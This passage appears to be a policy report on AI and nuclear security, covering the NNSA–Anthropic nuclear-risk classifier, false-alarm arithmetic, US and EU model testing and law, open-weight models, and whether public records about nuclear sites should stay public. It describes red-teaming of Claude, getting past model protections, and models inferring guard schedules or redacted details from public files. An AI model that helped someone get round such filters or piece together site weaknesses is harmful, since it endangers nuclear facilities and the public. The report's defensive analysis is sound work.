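One objection to informal channels is that they leave no public record and bind nobody. If a developer told a closed meeting that its next model could find vulnerable nuclear sites, the public would not know, and the developer could release the model anyway. The concern is greater when the industry pays for the meetings, as the Frontier Model Forum did in 2025.

The missing record is the easier problem to fix. Lackner and Kara published their conclusions from the private 2025 workshops, although readers cannot tell which opinions came from the companies. The Forum similarly publishes information on its website and keeps a private channel for vulnerabilities and threat intelligence, according to its director's written testimony to a US congressional committee in June (Meserole, 2026). The organisers of a standing channel could at least publish the agenda,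 the names of the organisations present and combined test results, much as the IAEA publishes yearly statistics from its database.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing information, which is continuous and usually voluntary, from reporting an incident to the authorities, which is usually a legal duty after a specific event. The Forum argues that if taking part in a discussion could trigger a duty to report, companies would say less and would not pass on warnings too minor for a formal report. The argument is plausible, but it also suits the Forum's members, who would have to do the reporting. The Forum says its first year of private sharing led to concrete improvements in its members' security, but it gives too little detail for outsiders to check.

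The IAEA's database is better evidence of what voluntary sharing can achieve, although its members are governments, not rival companies. It has lasted three decades and contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). But only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025, according to the trade news service NucNet. Some of the others may have had nothing to report. The number of reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, which the IAEA attributes to late reports of earlier events. The IAEA encourages states to report within 24 hours if they can, but admits that they rarely do.

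Voluntary sharing can therefore build up a useful picture over the years, but it is a poor way to give an urgent warning. If an AI company notices that a customer seems to be planning an attack on a nuclear site, it cannot wait for the next meeting, and it should not discuss the customer in front of its competitors. It needs to know which public authority to call, and that authority needs staff who can act on the information. The Forum recognises that a duty to report does not by itself create the ability to respond. A government would have to name the authority and decide whether the company must report to it.

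## What should AI developers do, and who checks them?

An AI company has to notice a dangerous customer before it can warn the authorities. Governments and nuclear experts also want developers to test how their models could contribute to a nuclear crime, add protections where the tests reveal a problem, and let someone outside the company check the results. Most of this work is voluntary. In the United States, much of it focuses on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, with less attention to nuclear risk.

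### A filter for nuclear questions

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Its experts *red-teamed* Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning they tried to make it give out dangerous information. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

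After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless much as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA could not share its classified knowledge of weapons, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

NNSA drew up a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they turned it into the filter. To test the filter without showing NNSA real users' conversations, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some harmless. It ran these through the filter and sent NNSA the scores. NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the filter, and they repeated the cycle.

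In preliminary tests the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. If the final test used about 300, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations could get through 80 of them without a mistake, so the test cannot show that false alarms are rare enough for a service with millions of users.

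Anthropic has since run the filter on a share of real Claude conversations. It caught the company's own red-teamers, who were sending harmful prompts without knowing that the filter was on. It also flagged harmless conversations when events in the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons. Anthropic cleared those with a second tool, which supplied the missing context by summarising several flagged conversations together.

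The filter covers only part of nuclear security. Its indicators concern the development of nuclear weapons, but the experts who met in 2025 worried more about AI that helps someone choose a site and plan a theft or sabotage. The filter might classify a question about when the guards at a power station change shifts as ordinary curiosity about nuclear energy.

Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those developers could easily adopt the tool. No other company appears to have announced adopting it. The Forum mentions classifiers that flag keywords as one possible measure, but it sees substantial uncertainty about what further measures are needed and whether the AI industry or the nuclear industry should take them.

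The partnership has been in doubt since early 2026 because of a largely unrelated dispute. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

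On 27 August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the wider federal restrictions, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep excluding the company, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The California ruling matters more for NNSA, which is not part of the Pentagon. But lifting a ban does not require an agency to work with the company, and it is unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude.

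### How many flags would be real?

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is very rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose users hold 10 million conversations with a model and 10 are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 |
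| Flagged | 9.5 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 9,990,000 |

The filter raises about 10,010 flags, of which 9.5 are real:

9.5 ÷ 10,010 ≈ 0.00095, or roughly one in a thousand

A company that passed every flag to the police would therefore report about a thousand innocent people for each guilty one. Many of the innocent would be students, journalists and nuclear engineers. If the false alarm rate were 3%, there would be 300,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 30,000 would be real. The false alarm rate matters far more here than the share of harmful conversations caught, because raising that share from 95% to 100% would catch only half a conversation more on average.

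A second check can remove most of the false alarms. In another of its systems, which blocks attempts to get round Claude's protections, Anthropic screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little computing power and sends only the flagged ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. Since the first stage doesn't refuse anything, it can be allowed to make more mistakes. If, in the example, a second stage clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real flags, about 100 false alarms and 9 real cases remain. One flag in twelve is then real, and human reviewers could read all of them. However, the two stages together now miss one harmful conversation in ten.

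That calculation is optimistic, because the second classifier is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless conversation if the first one did. Reviewers can also look at everything a flagged user has asked, since someone planning a theft will probably ask more than one suspicious question, while a student writing an essay may ask only one.

### What the US government tests

The main American body for testing AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations,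 according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that developers often give the centre a version of the model with its protections reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS.

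The centre's core work is on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Tom's Hardware. When the Commerce Department created the TRAINS taskforce in 2024, its remit included nuclear and radiological security, so the government may well be testing for nuclear risk in secret. If so, the public cannot tell how often it does this or what it finds.

The first test from CAISSI's partnership with the company Scale AI covers chemistry, a subject the government chose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test, DualChem, has 600 questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. The roughly 30 models that Scale tested answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best models about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Contrary to Scale's expectation, they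 did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

DualChem is a plausible template for testing AI models on nuclear security, because most questions about nuclear sites are ambiguous in the same way. Max Fenkell of Scale said the company could easily build such tests for any subject the government cares about. The questions would have to stay private, as DualChem's do, so that developers cannot train their models on them. The Frontier Model Forum already plans unclassified tests for nuclear security, but its members would be writing the tests for their own products. A government-owned version would avoid that conflict of interest.

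CAISSI may be too weak for the job. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute its findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

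Two newer federal schemes also don't mention nuclear risk by name. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and asks developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models instead, because they don't depend on money from developers. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are such centres, so this could also bring in nuclear expertise. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to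 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary promises. They agreed to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, and undergo outside audits and evaluations. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas to monitor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

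### What companies promise

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks that explain how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. The frameworks centre on *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which a company must add stronger protections. Jones noted in 2025 that the frameworks of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were voluntary, and suggested that nuclear policy experts could help refine them.

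Nuclear risk now has a smaller place in at least one of these frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic's weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but those in its 2026 model reports, CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1, meaning that it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. The company therefore released it with filters designed to block such requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) similarly treats nuclear and radiological threats as a subject for research, without the formal thresholds it sets for biological and chemical ones.

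The experts think nuclear material is harder to get than nuclear knowledge. That would justify giving bomb-making questions a lower priority, but it is a poor reason to neglect radiological weapons, where Amazon's experiment found that a model materially helped beginners. A company that sets thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons could miss a result like that.

Anthropic still assesses nuclear risk. It published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the California law SB 53, and says the framework covers radiological and nuclear threats as well as chemical, biological and cyber ones.

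Under all these frameworks, the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. Developers have begun to invite independent evaluators, but the Associated Press points out that developers can limit the evaluators' access or do without them. None of the evaluators has the power of a nuclear regulator, which can take away an operator's licence.

### What the law requires

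SB 53 is one of the few American laws that bind AI developers on this subject. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines to include expert-level help with making a nuclear or radiological weapon. It doesn't set the level of risk a company may accept.

The European Union's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of the training data. If a model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how to comply. The risks that signatories must always assess include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure,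 which would probably cover computer sabotage of a power reactor.

The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can itself evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers are closer to a nuclear regulator's than any in American law.

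Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
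- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties. That liability would not obviously extend to a thief who uses a model exactly as its developer intended.

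All three would leave stronger state laws in force. Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a rigorous federal system, and then only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risks.

The government has already stopped a release without any of these bills in force. On 12 June 2026 it cited a threat to national security and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026). A source told Axios that Anthropic had already completed the government's pre-release testing and been approved to release Fable.

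The order arose from a worry that users could undo the models' protections. *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026) reported that the order applied only to foreigners, but that Anthropic had to shut the models down for everyone to obey it, and that the government's legal authority remained in question. The administration had lifted the restrictions by 1 July. A nuclear operator that passes an inspection knows which rules it has met and how to appeal if the regulator changes its mind. Anthropic knew neither, and developers have less reason to volunteer for testing if approval gives them so little assurance.

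### Three objections

Companies cannot test for threats they are not allowed to know about. The Frontier Model Forum suggests avoiding weapons design and focusing on protecting material and facilities, but information about that is often secret too. The work with NNSA is a better solution because the agency turned its secrets into a list the company could use. This depends on a willing government, and a dispute over autonomous weapons put that help in doubt. A developer in another country would need a similar partner at home. Operators would also have to do some of the testing themselves, because no weapons agency knows the weaknesses of every civilian site.

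Harmful nuclear knowledge is also hard to separate from ordinary knowledge about infrastructure. An engineer at a chemical works and a saboteur may both ask how a cooling pump fails. A filter that blocked the question would hinder thousands of engineers, and removing the subject from a model's training data would make the model worse at maintenance work across industries. The Forum considers the effectiveness of such data filtering an open question.

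Reviewers can catch some misuse by judging a series of requests together when no single one is suspicious, as Anthropic does with flagged conversations. A question about a pump is unremarkable, but a user who also asks about the guards' shifts and the night staff's home addresses should raise concern. Nuclear sites also benefit from general work on cyber risk, because their systems overlap with those of other infrastructure. If CAISI finds that a model can break into industrial control systems and the developer fixes the problem, power reactors are safer even if nobody tested the model for nuclear risks. This work does much less to prevent physical theft or protect radioactive sources.

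The most serious objection concerns open-weight models. A filter like Anthropic's runs on the company's own computers, so it doesn't cover a model that people download and run elsewhere. They can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. The US government could force two of Anthropic's models offline in an afternoon, but it could not have recalled open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

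The EU's duties for AI models with systemic risk also apply to open-weight models, so a developer must assess the dangers of such a model before putting it on the European market. However, the European Commission would struggle to enforce a restriction against a Chinese company that simply posts its model online.

Protections on closed models therefore mainly give operators time to prepare. If a test shows that a closed model can work out the guards' response time at the site with the plutonium vault, the operator should expect an unrestricted model to do the same within months. Three to seven months may be long enough to change a patrol schedule or withdraw a document, but not to build a new wall or revise international guidance. Operators can use this time only if somebody tells them the test result, and no American law requires a developer or CAISSI to do so.

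## How much information about nuclear sites should stay public?

Withdrawing a document is one of the few defences an operator can put in place within months, but much of the information about nuclear sites is public on purpose. Regulators publish licence applications so that people living near a reactor can judge its safety. Environmental agencies publish studies of how a new plant would affect a river, and courts open their files in lawsuits. Many countries also have freedom of information laws, under which officials must release a record unless a specific exemption covers it. In some countries a classification mark doesn't automatically exempt a record, according to the IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), a draft guide for governments and operators.

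AI makes public files about nuclear sites easier to use for both residents and attackers. A resident could ask a model to find every change to a plant's flood defences since it opened, and an attacker could use the same model to look for weaknesses.

### How harmless records become sensitive together

Suppose a newspaper wants to know which town a president will visit on an unannounced tour. One town has published a notice closing its main street, a hotel there has cancelled a weekend's bookings, and the school has moved choir practice to the square. None of these facts is secret, but the newspaper could combine them to work out where the president is going.

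This is the problem of *aggregation*. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a paper by StJohn-Green and a co-author for the IAEA's computer security conference in May 2026, distinguishes it from inference. Aggregation is gathering the pieces, and inference is using them to work out something nobody published. Search engines made gathering easy years ago. Language models can help with inference as well, because they can often supply missing context.

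The experts whom Lackner and Kara consulted thought a model might also "fill in" redactions, the passages that officials black out before releasing a document. It could look for clues in the surrounding text, in unredacted documents on the same subject, or in documents about other plants of the same design, which may have published more. Lackner and Kara report no tests of how well models do this. A model may also guess wrong, and an attacker can't easily check the answer.

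Officials usually review documents one at a time, so they can easily miss sensitive information that emerges only when documents are combined. A site with 200 public documents requires 200 decisions, but those documents form 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 ÷ 2) and more than 1.3 million groups of three. No office could read all the combinations, so it would need software to search for the dangerous ones.

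The reviewer may also misjudge what matters to an attacker. According to the IAEA, an operator might see little value in the detailed settings of a safety control system, even though those settings could reveal a weakness. StJohn-Green gives the example of an operator that repairs faulty equipment and then treats the details of the fault as no longer important, although another site may still use the same equipment.

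### The IAEA's draft guide

The current international guidance is the IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015), number 23-G in the Nuclear Security Series. StJohn-Green argues that it treats information too much like nuclear material, as if a secret were safe as long as the document stays in its locked cabinet. A thief can copy a document without removing it, or work out its contents from other sources. In its 2022 plan for a replacement, the IAEA noted that computers can gather and transmit large quantities of information, which makes a leak more serious.

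The replacement is the 2025 draft of an Implementing Guide with the working number NST070, which the IAEA aimed to publish in 2026. In 2025 the agency's guidance committee put a revised title and scope to "silent approval", according to the *Chair's report* (2025), a summary from WNTI, the nuclear transport industry's association. The changes were meant to clarify national and international responsibilities.

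By September 2025 the text had reached Step 12, the last stage before publication for a guide of this kind, in which a deputy director general decides whether more consultation is necessary and editors prepare the text. *NST070*, a status page kept by Germany's reactor safety organisation, GRS, still listed it at Step 12 in early 2026. StJohn-Green was still describing a circulated draft in May, and the IAEA does not appear to have published the guide since.

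In the draft, the IAEA advises states to consider classifying a collection of records more strictly than any of its parts. States may also treat records that are harmless on their own as sensitive if the relationship between them would help an attacker. Copying is now so hard to limit that restricting access to photocopiers is no longer enough, so the IAEA wants the computer systems that hold sensitive records to have protection built in.

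The draft never mentions AI by name. It comes closest when it warns about attacks designed to mislead "human or machine based decision making" and advises reconsidering a record's classification when technology changes how sensitive it is. A regulator could use that advice to justify re-examining its files because of AI, but the IAEA doesn't tell it to. Leaving AI out may have been sensible, since a guide that takes four years or more to write would soon be out of date if it described particular models. StJohn-Green, who strongly supports the draft, thinks its general approach already suits AI.

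An annex gives examples of what states might publish and what they might protect. These are some of them:

| Subject | Usually not sensitive | Possibly confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | The existence of a guard force | The number on each shift at a site |
| Security exercises | The fact that an exercise took place | The scenario and the results |
| Maps | The position and limits of a site | Plans of the places that hold material |
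| Radioactive waste | Which sites store it and the total amounts | What a particular building contains |
| Licence applications | Those without detailed security information | Those that describe security measures in detail |

Safety cases, the documents in which an operator argues that its plant is safe, are harder to divide into public and confidential parts. The IAEA accepts that states could publish some of this information, but it lists details of possible hazards and of the effects of a radioactive release as confidential because they could help an attacker choose a target. People who live downwind want the same details to decide whether to object to the plant.

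The draft offers little help with records that are already public. The IAEA acknowledges that classifying such information may be impractical and that tightening the classification of widely distributed information may be impossible. A site's public records are spread among the nuclear regulator, environmental agencies, courts and suppliers, so nobody is responsible for the whole collection. The IAEA recommends a coordinating body where several authorities oversee information security. A state could ask that body to review the whole collection, though the body might have no power over a court.

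Lackner and Kara go further and suggest that governments may need to reconsider transparency. They propose that each state discuss it together with the balance between cyber and physical security and ways to make sites more resilient. These subjects are connected because a site that can withstand a well-informed attacker can publish more at less risk. Lackner and Kara don't propose withdrawing any particular kind of record.

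### What the United States did after 2001

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, took its entire website offline in October 2001, a month after the terrorist attacks of 11 September. It restored pages as staff reviewed them. In October 2004 the NRC closed its online document library for another review, after news reports that it contained sensitive details, and again restored the records in stages.

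The NRC kept tighter control of security inspection results, and in August 2004 it stopped publishing them for reactors. From 2006 it released the cover letters of inspection reports, which show whether a finding was minor or more serious without describing the weakness. A 2005 law also requires the NRC to report to Congress every year on its security inspections, in classified and public versions. Residents can therefore learn that a plant has performed badly, but they can't judge for themselves how badly.

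Secrecy went much further at a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, where Nuclear Fuel Services makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors. From 2004 the NRC withheld most of its correspondence about the plant to keep information from attackers. In March 2006 about 35 litres of a solution containing highly enriched uranium leaked, which could have led to an accidental nuclear chain reaction. Because of the secrecy rule, the public did not find out until more than a year later, from a report to Congress. After members of Congress objected, the NRC released many of the withheld documents.

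### The case against new secrecy

Erwin illustrates the main drawback of secrecy, that closed files can hide poor performance. An operator with a weak safety record has an obvious interest in calling the evidence sensitive, and if nobody outside can read it, independent groups can't press for repairs. The IAEA's draft could make this worse. Its sample training programme lists "information brokers and investigative journalists" who seek unauthorised access among the risks that staff should know about, alongside hostile intelligence services. Staff trained this way might become reluctant to answer a reporter's legitimate questions.

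Secrecy can also harm safety inside the industry. The IAEA warns that engineers may make mistakes if security rules keep essential design information from them. It adds that classifying too much information costs operators money and can conflict with transparency policies.

Withdrawing published information often comes too late. In 2009 the US Government Printing Office mistakenly put online a 266-page list of American civilian nuclear sites, prepared as a declaration to the IAEA. It removed the list after a newsletter drew attention to it, but other websites had already copied it. AI makes information harder to withdraw, because a model trained on a public file may retain some of its contents after the file is taken down. A mass withdrawal can also draw attention to the records that officials consider most dangerous.

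Deleting old records can help, because some attackers will not find the copies. But if a published file reveals when guards change shifts, the operator would do better to change the schedule, which makes every copy out of date. Some weaknesses, such as the position of a building, can't be changed this way, so the operator has to assume that attackers know about them and strengthen the site.

The argument for caution is stronger for records that officials have not yet released, because they can publish a withheld record later but can't take back a published one. The IAEA therefore advises states to consider, when they first classify information, how hard it will be to tighten the classification later. But this reasoning would justify withholding almost anything, so it needs a limit.

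### Ways to control release

Instead of choosing between publishing a record and locking it away, a regulator could use four partial measures.

Redaction removes the dangerous lines from a document and keeps the rest public. Readers can see that something is missing and challenge the decision. As AI gets better at filling gaps, though, officials need to check whether the missing fact appears elsewhere. Publishing a rewritten summary instead leaves fewer clues, but readers have to trust whoever wrote it.

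*Delay* suits information that is dangerous only for a short time. The IAEA gives the transport of radioactive material as an example of information that can be sensitive only briefly. A regulator could also publish the details of a security fault once the operator has repaired it and the regulator has checked that no other site has the same fault. Setting a publication date in advance would give the operator a reason to make the repair quickly. Delay doesn't help with the permanent layout of a building.

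Under *tiered access*, everyone can read a summary, and people with a good reason can read more. American licensing hearings already work somewhat like this, since participants can apply to see protected documents if they agree to keep them confidential. The IAEA recommends keeping lists of authorised readers and detecting unusually large transfers, which would make it harder to collect files in bulk for an AI model. The drawback is that an expert acting for a resident can read the full file but can't tell the neighbours what it contains.

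*Review before release* is the best suited to preventing aggregation, because reviewers can compare a new record with those already public. The IAEA suggests it for conference presentations, web posts and technical specifications. It also advises each organisation to handle all requests for sensitive information through a single office if possible. Otherwise someone can ask several departments, and their uncoordinated answers may reveal something the organisation meant to keep secret.

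AI could help with such a review. Suppose the operator of the site with the plutonium vault tests an environmental report before publishing it. A model finds the guards' response time in two of twenty attempts using only documents that are already public. When the staff add the report, it finds the time in twelve of twenty, so they rewrite the passage that reveals it.

If the scores had been fourteen and fifteen, withholding the report would have achieved almost nothing. The operator would have done better to publish it and change how the guards respond. This test limits what officials can withhold, because they would have to show that a record adds to what an attacker could already work out. The test would miss secrets that nobody thought to ask about, and a stronger model might succeed next year where this one failed. The operator also shouldn't be the only judge, because it might call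 a merely embarrassing record dangerous. In its draft, the IAEA says that states could set up a way to resolve disagreements between the government and others about what to withhold.

### Explaining what stays secret

Even a fair rule will look like a cover-up if officials can't explain it. The IAEA held its first training course on public communication in nuclear security from 15 to 17 June 2026 in Seibersdorf, Austria. The 27 participants, from 25 countries, were communication experts and nuclear security professionals, according to Halldale's *IAEA Holds First Public Communication Training* (2026). They practised with scenarios about major public events, insider threats, computer security threats and the response to a security incident. The agency developed the course after requests from countries and advice from its Advisory Group on Nuclear Security. It planned another for October.

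The course outline in the IAEA's *Public Communication in Nuclear Security* covers the challenges of talking about security, work with interested groups and communication after an incident. It doesn't mention AI or rules for releasing records. The course should help spokespeople explain why a file is closed, but each government still has to decide which files to close.

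## Which AI tools should be built, and how should they be tested?

An operator that can't hide every weakness of its site must be good at detecting intruders. In 2025 the US Office of International Nuclear Security, part of NNSA, set up a task force to find out what the office could usefully do about AI for this and other purposes. The task force sent a questionnaire to 15 experts at four national laboratories and held two discussions with them in August. Baweja and colleagues published the answers that September.

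### What the laboratory experts wanted

A majority of the experts gave top priority to monitoring a site's physical security, which covers its cameras, perimeter sensors and deciding whether an alarm is real. Cyber security had similar support. Many also chose detecting insiders, and several called insiders their greatest concern.

The ranking is rough, because Baweja and colleagues give no vote counts and some experts answered as a group. All the experts worked for American government laboratories, and more than half of the people named in the acknowledgements were from one laboratory, Oak Ridge. The foreign operators and regulators the office exists to help might have answered differently.

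Only one expert thought the office should develop its own AI tools. Most preferred commercial or academic ones, and many wanted the office to help its foreign partners evaluate and adapt them. The experts also generally agreed that it should not certify products. Baweja and colleagues turned the answers into six activities, in order of priority:

1. Develop methods for testing particular uses of AI, such as perimeter alarms or video analysis.
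2. Write realistic scenarios for those tests.
3. Collect case studies and lessons from the first users.
4. Help partners use the test methods to write regulations or their own checking procedures.
5. Advise partners on how to judge AI against their own requirements, without setting benchmarks for them.
6. Teach security managers, operators and regulators the basics of AI.

Four of the six concern testing. A security manager who hears that a product is "96% accurate" needs to know how many intruders the vendor tested it on, in what weather, and how many false alarms it raised.

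The experts disagreed about language models. Several saw them as "information assistants" that could summarise incident reports and regulations. Some suggested using them to write exercise scenarios with attacks that staff might not think of, and one imagined managers querying the plant's equipment in plain language. Another saw "no clear use case" for them. Others worried that the models might invent facts, or about using models that a hostile country had trained.

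Language models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so it is harder now to argue that they are useless. Errors are still a concern, because a summary that omits one step of an emergency procedure could do real harm. Baweja and colleagues suggest that the office could first use the models itself, for instance to draft training material. A person would presumably check the draft, and a mistake would matter less there than at a partner's nuclear site.

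### How an AI perimeter alarm works

Radars and cameras at a fence react to rain, animals and blowing grass as well as to people. The operator can make them less sensitive, but then they may miss a stealthy intruder. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) reproduces a radar screen from a brief rain shower, with about 100 *nuisance alarms* (alarms that no intruder caused) and one real alarm, which a guard could not realistically pick out.

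John Russell works at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that developed a filter for this problem with a small company, Management Sciences Inc. The filter, Deliberate Motion Analytics, takes signals from several kinds of sensor, such as radar, thermal cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It joins signals that are close together in place and time into tracks, then examines the position, direction and speed of each track. A swaying branch keeps returning to the same place, while a person heading for the fence gets closer to it. The filter raises an alarm only for deliberate motion towards the site. A camera then turns to the spot, and a human officer looks at the picture.

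The software also needs a rule for combining sensors. If the radar and the camera must both detect something, rain that triggers only the radar causes no alarm, but a camera facing the sun could make the whole system miss an intruder. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the system misses fewer people but raises more nuisance alarms. Sandia's filter switches between the two rules.

### How testers measure it

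Tests of intrusion detection tools should report both the share of intruders detected and the number of nuisance alarms a day, because a system that alarms constantly would detect every intruder.

Under the American guidance, summarised by Horowitz (2026) in *Topical Report for DMA*, an alarm system should detect a person weighing 35 kilograms or more who walks, runs, crawls, jumps or rolls across the perimeter. Testers should be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of attempts. Each zone, usually no more than 100 metres long, should have at most one nuisance alarm and one false alarm a day. The guidance defines a false alarm as one whose cause nobody can find.

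Under one common procedure, testers make 30 attempts at the weakest part of a zone, and the system has to detect all of them. The number comes from a simple calculation. If a system really detects 90% of intruders, the chance that it detects 30 in a row is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

A system with a true detection rate of 90% would detect 30 out of 30 about one time in 25, and a worse system would do so less often. Testers who see 30 detections out of 30 can therefore be more than 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%. To be equally confident of a 99% detection rate, they would need about 300 attempts without a miss.

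### What a filter does to detection

Suppose the hypothetical site with the plutonium vault has 1,000 nuisance alarms a day, and its sensors detect 90% of intrusions. The operator installs a filter that removes 95% of the nuisance alarms but also discards 1% of the real ones. Before the filter, staff worn out by constant alarms wrongly dismissed one real alarm in ten, and now they dismiss one in fifty.

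| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance alarms a day | 1,000 | 50 |
| Average time between them | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Intrusions that produce an alarm for the staff | 90% | 89.1% |
| Real alarms that the staff recognise | 90% | 98% |
| Intrusions that the staff recognise | 81% | 87.3% |

The filter lowers the system's own detection rate from 90% to 89.1% (0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891). It still improves security in this example because the staff pay more attention to the remaining alarms. If they had been just as attentive without it, the filter would have made the site slightly less secure. The benefit therefore depends on how well tired staff judge alarms, which a test of the software alone can't measure.

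With the filter in place, the operator could also make the sensors more sensitive. If the sensors then detected 95% of intrusions and raised 3,000 nuisance alarms a day, the filter would leave 150 of those alarms and pass on 94% of all intrusions. The site would have fewer alarms and better detection than it started with.

Thirty attempts are too few to reliably reveal that a filter discards 1% of real alarms, because such a filter would discard none of the 30 about three times in four (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). Testers could reduce the work by recording the sensor signals from earlier trials and running them through each new version of the filter. They should also check whether the discarded alarms have something in common. A 1% loss is tolerable if it is random, but much worse if the filter misses nearly everyone who approaches in one way.

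The filter in the example also leaves too many alarms. If the perimeter has 16 zones, 50 alarms a day is about three per zone, three times the American goal.

Baweja and colleagues suggest measuring the success of AI projects by staff hours saved, faster detection and response, shorter investigations and cheaper training. A filter that discarded too many real alarms could score well on all four, so the test methods at the top of their list would also have to measure the share of intruders the system misses.

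### Published trials

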